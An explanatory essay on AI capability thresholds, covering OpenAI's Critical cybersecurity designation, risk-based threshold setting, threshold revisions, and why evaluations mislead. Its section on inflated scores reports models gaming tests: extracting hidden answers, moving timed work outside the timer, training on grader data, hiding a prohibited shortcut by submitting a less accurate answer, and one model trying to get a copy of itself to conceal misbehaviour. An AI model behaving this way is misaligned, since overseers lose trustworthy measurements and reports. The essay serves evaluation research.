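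OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out this level, a conclusion it had reached only the night before, from a few days of evaluations. It immediately paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and extended monitoring to all uses in which the model acted on its own. OpenAI treated doubt as enough reason to apply the less burdensome safeguards, as the cost rule recommends when a miss would do much more harm than a false alarm.

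Some of the later responses were more disruptive. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. But OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, so only part of the delay is evidence of how well the capability threshold worked.

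#### The evidence behind the designation

OpenAI had 25 days between the first announcement and the September 1 designation, and its tests in that time show how hard it would have been to rely on a fixed score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, which runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra did far better on the new version than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two previously unreported flaws during the test.

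Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a browser attack that could take control of the computer when someone opened a web page file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

This evidence is impressive, but deciding whether it meets the definition still takes judgement. The definition requires success against "many" critical systems, while OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system. The definition also requires success "without human intervention", while OpenAI says in its announcement that no person has to guide each step, which is an easier condition to satisfy. OpenAI may have had evidence it didn't publish. Someone applying the definition more strictly could still have left Astra at the High level for longer, so OpenAI's judgement made it more cautious in this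 case than the exact wording required.

The order of events was also convenient for OpenAI. It restarted its largest training run four days before the designation, and by the time it declared Astra Critical, it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release. Because OpenAI had acted while still in doubt, it had done most of the work before the formal requirement applied. A less careful company could use the same sequence to postpone an awkward designation until it no longer had consequences. OpenAI avoided the worst of this problem by announcing its doubt, and some of its pauses, in August.

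#### What happens after the highest level

Eight weeks after Astra's designation, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a much cheaper model that also meets the Critical threshold. Its users include ordinary ChatGPT subscribers. As an example of its work, OpenAI describes it reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software. Help Net Security reports that Terra has the same protections OpenAI built for Astra.

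A Critical designation therefore requires the company to maintain certain safeguards but isn't a ban. It also applies to every later model of similar ability. Because Critical is the framework's highest cybersecurity level, a model twice as dangerous as Astra would receive the same label, and there is no further threshold to signal the next large increase in capability.

OpenAI has begun to rely on other checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes one safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI released Terra at the Critical level but held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reaching the Critical level therefore doesn't by itself block a release.

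The company said in August that it would revise the framework to cover both training and deployment and to better suit future models. At the end of October, Help Net Security was still using the April 2025 version to explain Terra's designation. The November post sets out stronger requirements but doesn't give a new number or add a level above Critical.

### Deriving a threshold from acceptable risk

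OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels describe what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues propose choosing which abilities mark the limit by starting from how much risk society will accept. A *risk threshold* limits the probability of a given harm. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

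Other industries already use such limits. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death for a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

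To get from a risk threshold to a capability threshold, a company needs a threat model that connects abilities to harm. Koessler and colleagues describe the steps in general terms, and an invented example shows how they might work. Suppose society will accept a 1% chance per year that criminals use a certain model to shut down a power grid. Fifty groups try each year, and without the model they have practically no chance. Each group's chance of success can then be at most about 0.02%, because

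$$1 - (1 - 0.0002)^{50} \approx 0.01$$

If the attack has four independent stages, and the model succeeds at each with probability $s$, then $s^4$ must stay below 0.0002, so $s$ must stay below 12%, which evaluators can test. If safeguards stopped 95% of the groups from using the model, the limit on $s$ would rise to 25%.

The number of groups is the weakest part of this estimate. If it were 500 instead of 50, the yearly risk from a model at the 12% limit would rise from 1% to nearly 10%. But keeping the risk at 1% would only require lowering the capability threshold from 12% to 7%, because a small reduction at every stage multiplies into a large reduction overall. A poor risk estimate can therefore still give a fairly useful capability threshold for attacks with many stages. The calculation is based on the stages being independent, so it understates the danger if success at one stage makes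 success at the next more likely.

Koessler and colleagues see advantages in this approach. It puts different dangers on one scale, so that a company doesn't accept a much higher risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. It also makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has a valuable model, that whatever risk the model poses must be acceptable. They criticise companies for asking mostly whether an ability could cause great harm, rather than how likely that harm is. This can make thresholds too strict if few criminals would get access to the model.

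They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, without following the resulting numbers automatically, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a company that has to stop above a certain estimate has a reason to produce a low one. Deciding how much risk to accept also means weighing harms against benefits, which calculation can't settle.

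### Fixed numbers or expert judgement

In December 2025, more than a year after that paper, an assessment of AI companies' safety practices faulted them for publishing no quantitative thresholds. Without a number, outsiders can't tell whether a model has passed the threshold, and the company can always find a reason to delay acting. A partly numerical rule can also leave a lot to argue about, as Anthropic's disagreement with METR's Ajeya Cotra over its threshold shows.

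Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests would determine whether a model has crossed its thresholds. Astra's score on ExploitBench supports this position. If OpenAI had committed a year earlier to act at 90%, the score would have triggered that commitment, but nobody would have known how much of the score came from memory. Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence for RAND, also prefer to follow several indicators without tying any of them to an automatic response.

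OpenAI takes a position in between. It wants thresholds that apply to every developer but accepts that interpreting them "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". It also wants the standards to allow different technical approaches, which makes it harder to choose a single number.

Whether a number should trigger a response automatically depends largely on what the response is. An automatic rule will sometimes be wrong, which is tolerable if it only starts a new round of tests or cuts a model's internet access. A mistaken rule that stops training for a year would be very costly, and people would probably ignore or repeal it. Numbers are therefore most useful at low thresholds, where crossing one means a company must look closely at a model it would rather release. Stopping training for a long time needs more evidence than one score.

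The use of judgement also needs rules, because the people exercising it usually work for the company that wants to sell the model. At a minimum, a policy should specify who decides and what happens while they are deciding. The GovAI post finds little of this in Google DeepMind's policy, which doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when staff disagree, and provides for involving outsiders only "as needed". OpenAI names an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, but says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

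OpenAI's 30-minute rule, applied on a larger scale, would be a useful default. Safeguards would begin once a model exceeded a published score, and the company could end them only by showing that the alarm was false and publishing its reasons. This would keep the threshold simple, leave room for expert judgement, and give the company a reason to do the necessary tests quickly.

Outsiders could also make the decision. Gupta reports that Amodei's proposals for legislation include government-approved tests and third-party audits that could block the deployment of unsafe systems. Auditors would still need judgement, but they would have less to gain from a favourable answer.

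### Changing the threshold as models approach it

Developers often revise their thresholds as their models get close to them, which can lead to accusations that they are doing so to avoid crossing them. Anthropic made its doubling threshold harder to reach three months after it measured an acceleration. OpenAI announced its revision 11 days after it said Astra might have reached the Critical level.

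Such changes do harm whether or not anyone can prove bad faith. Consider again a test that goes off for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If 2% of models are dangerous, silence lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 2% to 0.2%. If the company redefines the threshold in half of the cases where the test would have gone off, the test stays silent for 55% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones, and silence lowers the probability only to 1.2%. If the company always redefines the threshold in time, outsiders learn nothing from silence.

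The developers reply that their early thresholds were often poor and that they have since learned a great deal. Flynn and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's changes as lessons from using earlier versions of the policy. OpenAI said that recent progress called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, according to Constantin. The Hugging Face incident gave OpenAI a strong reason to change its rules. It had focused its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest and was not monitoring the model that broke in, because it had underestimated what that model could do.

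It also matters whether a revision tightens or loosens the rules. With its tracked levels, Google DeepMind responds earlier than before, and its new security standard adds protection against insiders and well-funded attackers. In August, OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. These revisions may have been late, but they didn't exempt any model from safeguards. Anthropic's July change deserves more suspicion because it excluded cases that the previous version would have counted, although the company gave a reason.

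A company accused of changing a threshold to let a model through could answer much of the charge by applying the old and new versions to the same models and publishing both results. Readers could then see whether the new version lets through a model that the old one would have stopped, and judge the company's explanation. The company could also keep the old threshold in force until it had finished assessing any model already in training, so that it couldn't change the rule after seeing that model's score.

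Risk thresholds offer further protection because a company that changes its capability threshold has to explain which fact about the world has changed. Suppose a company has committed to the 1% limit in the power grid example, and its capability threshold is a 12% success rate at each stage. If it later finds that the attack needs only three stages, the capability threshold should fall to about 6%. If it finds that better safeguards keep out most of the criminals, the capability threshold can rise. The 1% limit stays the same in either case.

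## Why tripwires give false alarms and miss real dangers

A well-placed threshold is of little use if developers compare it with the wrong score. The score may be too high because the model cheated or got lucky, or too low because the testers didn't draw out its full ability. Even a correct score can mislead developers if the test has little to do with the harm.

### Scores inflated by cheating

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR (2026) says a model cheats when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it included code in its trial submissions that was meant to reveal the hidden tests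 that would decide its score.

The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

A tripwire set at 50 hours would go off under two of these rules but not the third, even though the model and its attempts are the same.

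The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers discard those four tasks. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. That may be wrong, because a model that finds a shortcut has no need to try. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding cheating attempts threw away data from some of METR's most informative tasks, although this approach seems fairer.

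METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research.

An inflated score can still be evidence of a different danger. A model that extracts a hidden answer hasn't shown that it can do research, but extracting the answer takes some skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Testers who discard such an attempt when they assess automated research should still count it when they assess hacking.

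Claude Mythos Preview cheated on two tests in Anthropic's AI research suite, in ways Anthropic hadn't seen there before. When asked to speed up a training program, it moved the work into a function that ran outside the timed section. If a program takes 100 seconds and the timer covers 90 of them, moving 80 seconds of work outside the timer makes the program look nine times as fast, though it still takes 100 seconds. In a forecasting task, the model found the data the grader would use for scoring and trained on it.

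#### Reviewing the transcripts

The usual remedy is to read the record of what the model did. Anthropic's software checks every transcript for cheating and technical faults. The company excluded all attempts with these problems from Mythos Preview's final scores, and people checked the highest-scoring attempts.

Checking a model's results for cheating works only if the cheating is visible. An early version of Mythos Preview accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then reasoned that the answer it submitted shouldn't be too accurate. A reviewer who looked only for suspiciously good answers would have missed the cheating. METR takes some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It would worry more if later models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better.

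There are also too many transcripts for people to read, so AI models do much of the reviewing. In November, Anthropic warned that AI judges can overlook harmful information and favour longer answers and models from their own company, according to Business Standard. A judge might rate an answer safe because it includes a warning, even though it also includes harmful information.

Reviewers can introduce bias by checking only the alarming results. When Anthropic surveyed 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6, five thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, or probably could after three months of work on its tools. The company contacted all five. Each had either meant an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic on reflection, so the final count was zero. Anthropic describes no similar check on the other 11, and rechecking the five could only lower the count. Low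 scores also need checking, since on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Anthropic found that its grader had marked some successful solutions as wrong.

### Lucky results

A score can also be too high by chance. In February 2026, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that this apparently sharp acceleration might be a statistical artefact, because METR's confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. METR's David Rein had warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

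Repeating a test shows how much of a result is luck. METR did this when it asked six models to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

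The number of repeats needed depends on how small the gain is. Suppose the training time varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1%. If testers average $n$ runs of the old program and $n$ of the new one, the standard error of the difference is

$$1\% \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For a gain of 1% to be twice the standard error, $n$ has to be 8, which means 16 runs in all. With one run of each, a difference of 1% would be almost no evidence of a real gain.

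Whether testers report the average or the best result also matters. Anthropic runs each test in its research suite 30 times and usually reports the maximum. A model with a 5% chance of passing a threshold on each attempt has a 79% chance of passing it at least once in 30. Reporting the maximum is reasonable for ruling out an ability, because anyone who misuses a model can also try 30 times. It would be misleading in a comparison with a person who had only one attempt.

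Repeated runs don't remove an error that all the runs share, such as a faulty grader. They also wouldn't have narrowed METR's interval for Opus 4.6 by much, because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for the model.

### When high scores don't carry over to harm

A model may really be good at a test without being good at the thing people fear. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's time horizons have almost no bearing on whether AI will soon replace skilled workers, because the tasks are so unlike real work. A computer can score them all, none involves dealing with other people or AI systems, and mistakes seldom have consequences. METR itself lists these differences. They have become more important because, as Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer. Models therefore tend to improve fastest on the kinds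 of task that are easiest to score.

#### The novice biology trial

The best evidence on this question comes from biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the people who ran the trial described here. That score might have set off a tripwire for biological weapons, but it didn't show whether a beginner could do the laboratory work with a model's help.

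*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The core tasks, in order, were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus.

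Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the 95% confidence interval was 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The participants with AI did better in other ways. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of them also got through 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues designed an analysis that combined all the tasks. It estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

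#### Why the trial doesn't settle the matter

The trial was too small for such a difficult task. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

A non-significant result proves little here. The trial had a 64% chance of producing one if AI doubled the odds, and about a 95% chance if AI had no effect. The likelihood ratio is $0.64/0.95 \approx 0.67$, so by Bayes' rule, someone who had thought the two equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40%. The same calculation lowers the probability of a tripling from 50% to 22%. The actual result is slightly stronger evidence than non-significance alone, because the AI group did a little worse, but it is still mainly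 evidence against a large effect.

The trial also used models from mid-2025, and AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

Some participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. But people who used AI more weren't noticeably more successful at growing cells, so heavier use might not have helped. The models also often gave the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

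AI helps novices far more with biology tasks they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't getting all they could from them. Skilled users might get more, but the laboratory trial didn't include any.

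The trial has still improved people's estimates of the danger. Most experts had expected AI to help more, and some lowered their estimates of the risk. Forecasters' estimates also moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters thought that if a later trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Even a large benefit in the laboratory would carry over only partly to harm, because an attacker must also get many other things right.

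A good remedy for misleading scores is therefore to run more trials with real people and real equipment, but these are slow. This trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of a major biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The METR post suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests. That might work for models a company can later withdraw or restrict, but not for models whose weights anyone can download.

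### More indicators, more false alarms

Developers can reduce their dependence on any single score by watching many indicators. The drawback is that each one can raise a false alarm. Suppose a developer watches 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of going off for a harmless model. The chance that at least one goes off is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A company that tested four harmless models a year in this way would have a false alarm for two or three of them.

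Making each threshold stricter reduces false alarms but causes more missed signals. In the earlier example with normal distributions, harmless models scored 50 on average and dangerous ones 70, with a standard deviation of 10. The table applies those figures to all 20 tests. The last column is for a danger that only one of the tests can detect.

| Rule | Chance of any false alarm | Chance that the relevant test misses the danger |
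|---|---|---|
| Respond if any test goes off, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each | 64% | 36% |
| Respond only if a second, independent test of the same ability also goes off | 5% | 59% |
| Tighten each test to a false-alarm rate of 0.26% | 5% | 79% |

Retesting removes as many false alarms as tightening the thresholds does, and it misses fewer dangers. But the second test has to use new tasks, because a model that had memorised the answers to the first test would pass it again.

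Real indicators usually aren't independent. If all 20 always went off together, the chance of a false alarm would be only 5%, but watching 20 would be no more informative than watching one.

### What a false alarm costs

An alarm can delay a release for months, as it did with OpenAI's language model GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

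In the meantime, other researchers couldn't properly check OpenAI's results, and some accused the company of seeking publicity. The delay also achieved little, because two graduate students published a copy of about the same size in August.

The fears about GPT-2 now look exaggerated, and a warning that comes to nothing makes the next one easier to dismiss. But GPT-2 is an imperfect example of a false alarm. OpenAI relied on its own judgement rather than an agreed threshold, and the lack of misuse is weaker evidence than it seems, because for most of that time people had only the smaller versions.

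Safeguards that stay in place after a false alarm may continue to stop scientists from getting answers to legitimate questions. METR's post recommends building safeguards before they are urgently needed, partly so that developers can use customer complaints to reduce such mistakes.

### Weak elicitation

The main cause of missed signals is probably weak elicitation. A model's score depends on its *scaffold*, the software that gives it instructions, tools and a way to keep track of its work. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with two scaffolds on the same task, which was to speed up a kernel. The company estimated that a 200-fold speed-up would take an expert about eight hours and a 300-fold one about 40. These are the best results for three models:

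| Model and scaffold | Speed-up | Mark reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, standard | 252 times | 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 190 times | Below 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, experimental | 427 times | 40 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, standard | 399 times | 40 hours |

Opus 4.6 seemed worse than its predecessor with the standard scaffold, but with the experimental one it beat even its more capable successor. Anthropic concluded that the available tools had been holding Opus 4.6 back. These are maximum scores, so luck may explain part of the gap, but a tripwire set at either of the other models' scores would have gone off only with the experimental scaffold.

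The choice of test problems can also hide an ability. Anthropic removed the two most useful flaws from its test of attacks on the Firefox browser, which should have made the test harder, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that the model had recognised those two flaws as promising but failed to exploit them. Without them, it explored the others more thoroughly.

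Sometimes the fault is a simple mistake. Anthropic found that a bug in its research tests had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text at once, even when they could handle a million. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6, and the corrected scores didn't change its conclusions.

The remedy is to put as much effort into elicitation as a determined user would, by trying several scaffolds, improving the instructions after each failure and allowing plenty of time. But nobody can prove that a better scaffold doesn't exist, and other people may take months after a release to build one. A developer can allow for this by lowering the threshold. The experimental scaffold raised Opus 4.6's best score by a factor of 2.25. A developer who expected a gain of that size would have lowered the 300-fold threshold to $300/2.25 \approx 133$, and the standard result of 190 would have triggered it. However, the factor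 varies between tasks and becomes known only when someone has built the better scaffold.

### Tests that are too short or too narrow

A test can also end while the model's score is still rising. Outside testers who studied how well Mythos Preview could do AI research told Anthropic that they had been very short of time, which is partly why the model found only four of the five insights in their unpublished problem. Those results are lower bounds, as are its scores on simulated cyberattacks, which were still rising at the token limit. If a score is below the threshold but still rising when the test stops, it is sensible to treat the test as inconclusive. Testers can extend the test until the score levels off, but a government or a large criminal group may be able to afford a longer run.

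Other dangers trigger no alarm because nobody has set a tripwire for them. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had no capability threshold for cybersecurity. Two months later, it withheld Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of the model's hacking ability, and stated that the policy hadn't required this. The company noticed the danger without a tripwire, but a less cautious one might have released the model without breaking its own rules.

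A test may also target the right danger but miss it because, like many safety tests, it consists of a single request, while real users can ask again. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative, so that each question looks harmless. If a model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, and its answers are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in a conversation of 20 answers is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%. Anthropic recommends simulating whole conversations and failing the model if any answer is inappropriate.

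#### Combining different kinds of evidence

Indicators that fail for different reasons make a miss less likely. If three independent tests each miss a danger 36% of the time, all three will miss it only $0.36^3$, or 4.7%, of the time. But tests run by the same team with the same scaffold aren't independent. If there is a 10% chance that poor elicitation spoils all three, the chance of a complete miss rises to

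$$0.10 + (0.90 \times 0.047) \approx 0.14$$

A fourth test with the same scaffold would barely help, since most of that 14% comes from the shared fault. Expert probing, a trial with real users or incident reports would help more. These also give false alarms, so developers still need to confirm an alarm before taking a major step. They also don't fully protect against a model that recognises a test or underperforms on purpose.

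### Sudden jumps in ability

A developer may test a model properly and still have no warning that the next one will be much better. Researchers have argued for years about how often this happens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. As models grew, their scores stayed close to chance and then rose sharply, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the earlier results.

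Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it completes each step with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of success is $p^{10}$:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
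|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

If only whole tasks are scored, a model's score will stay near zero until the model is already quite good at each step, and then jump. Scores for the individual steps would show steady improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many apparent jumps disappeared when they used scores of this kind.

This correction was important, but sudden jumps can still be dangerous. A cyberattack that fails at the ninth step does much less damage than one that succeeds, so the all-or-nothing score better reflects the danger. Scoring each step gives an earlier warning, so developers need both scores. Anthropic's Firefox test similarly gives half a point to a model that gains partial control of the program and a full point to one that can run any code.

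The dispute continues, but much of it is now about prediction. Overall measures such as capability indexes and perplexity often change fairly smoothly, but the abilities that come with a given score can still be hard to predict, as OpenAI found. Scoring each step helps only if the testers know what the steps are. Testers must also guess how success at the steps combines, because a model that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than $p^{10}$.

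Even frequent testing during training can't guarantee a warning, because a better scaffold can produce a jump in performance without new training, as it did for Opus 4.6 on the kernel task. Developers therefore need to repeat important tests when the scaffold improves, as well as when they train a new model.

### What outside testers can add

Outside testers can catch errors that a developer overlooks, because they bring different tasks and methods and don't profit from the model's release. They need more than ordinary access to do this well. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual guardrails, a guide to setting up its software and access to the model's raw reasoning. It also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to make another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

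METR had this access under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. According to METR, the two had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidential information, and the review didn't change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

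After cheating spoiled its own measurement, METR also relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI. Independent testers can't correct a developer's errors if they have to use the developer's numbers, so they need enough time and access to run the important tests themselves. Even then, they might not detect a model that has learned to evade monitoring. METR says nobody can check for this in a normal pre-release test, because the check requires deep access to the company's internal systems.
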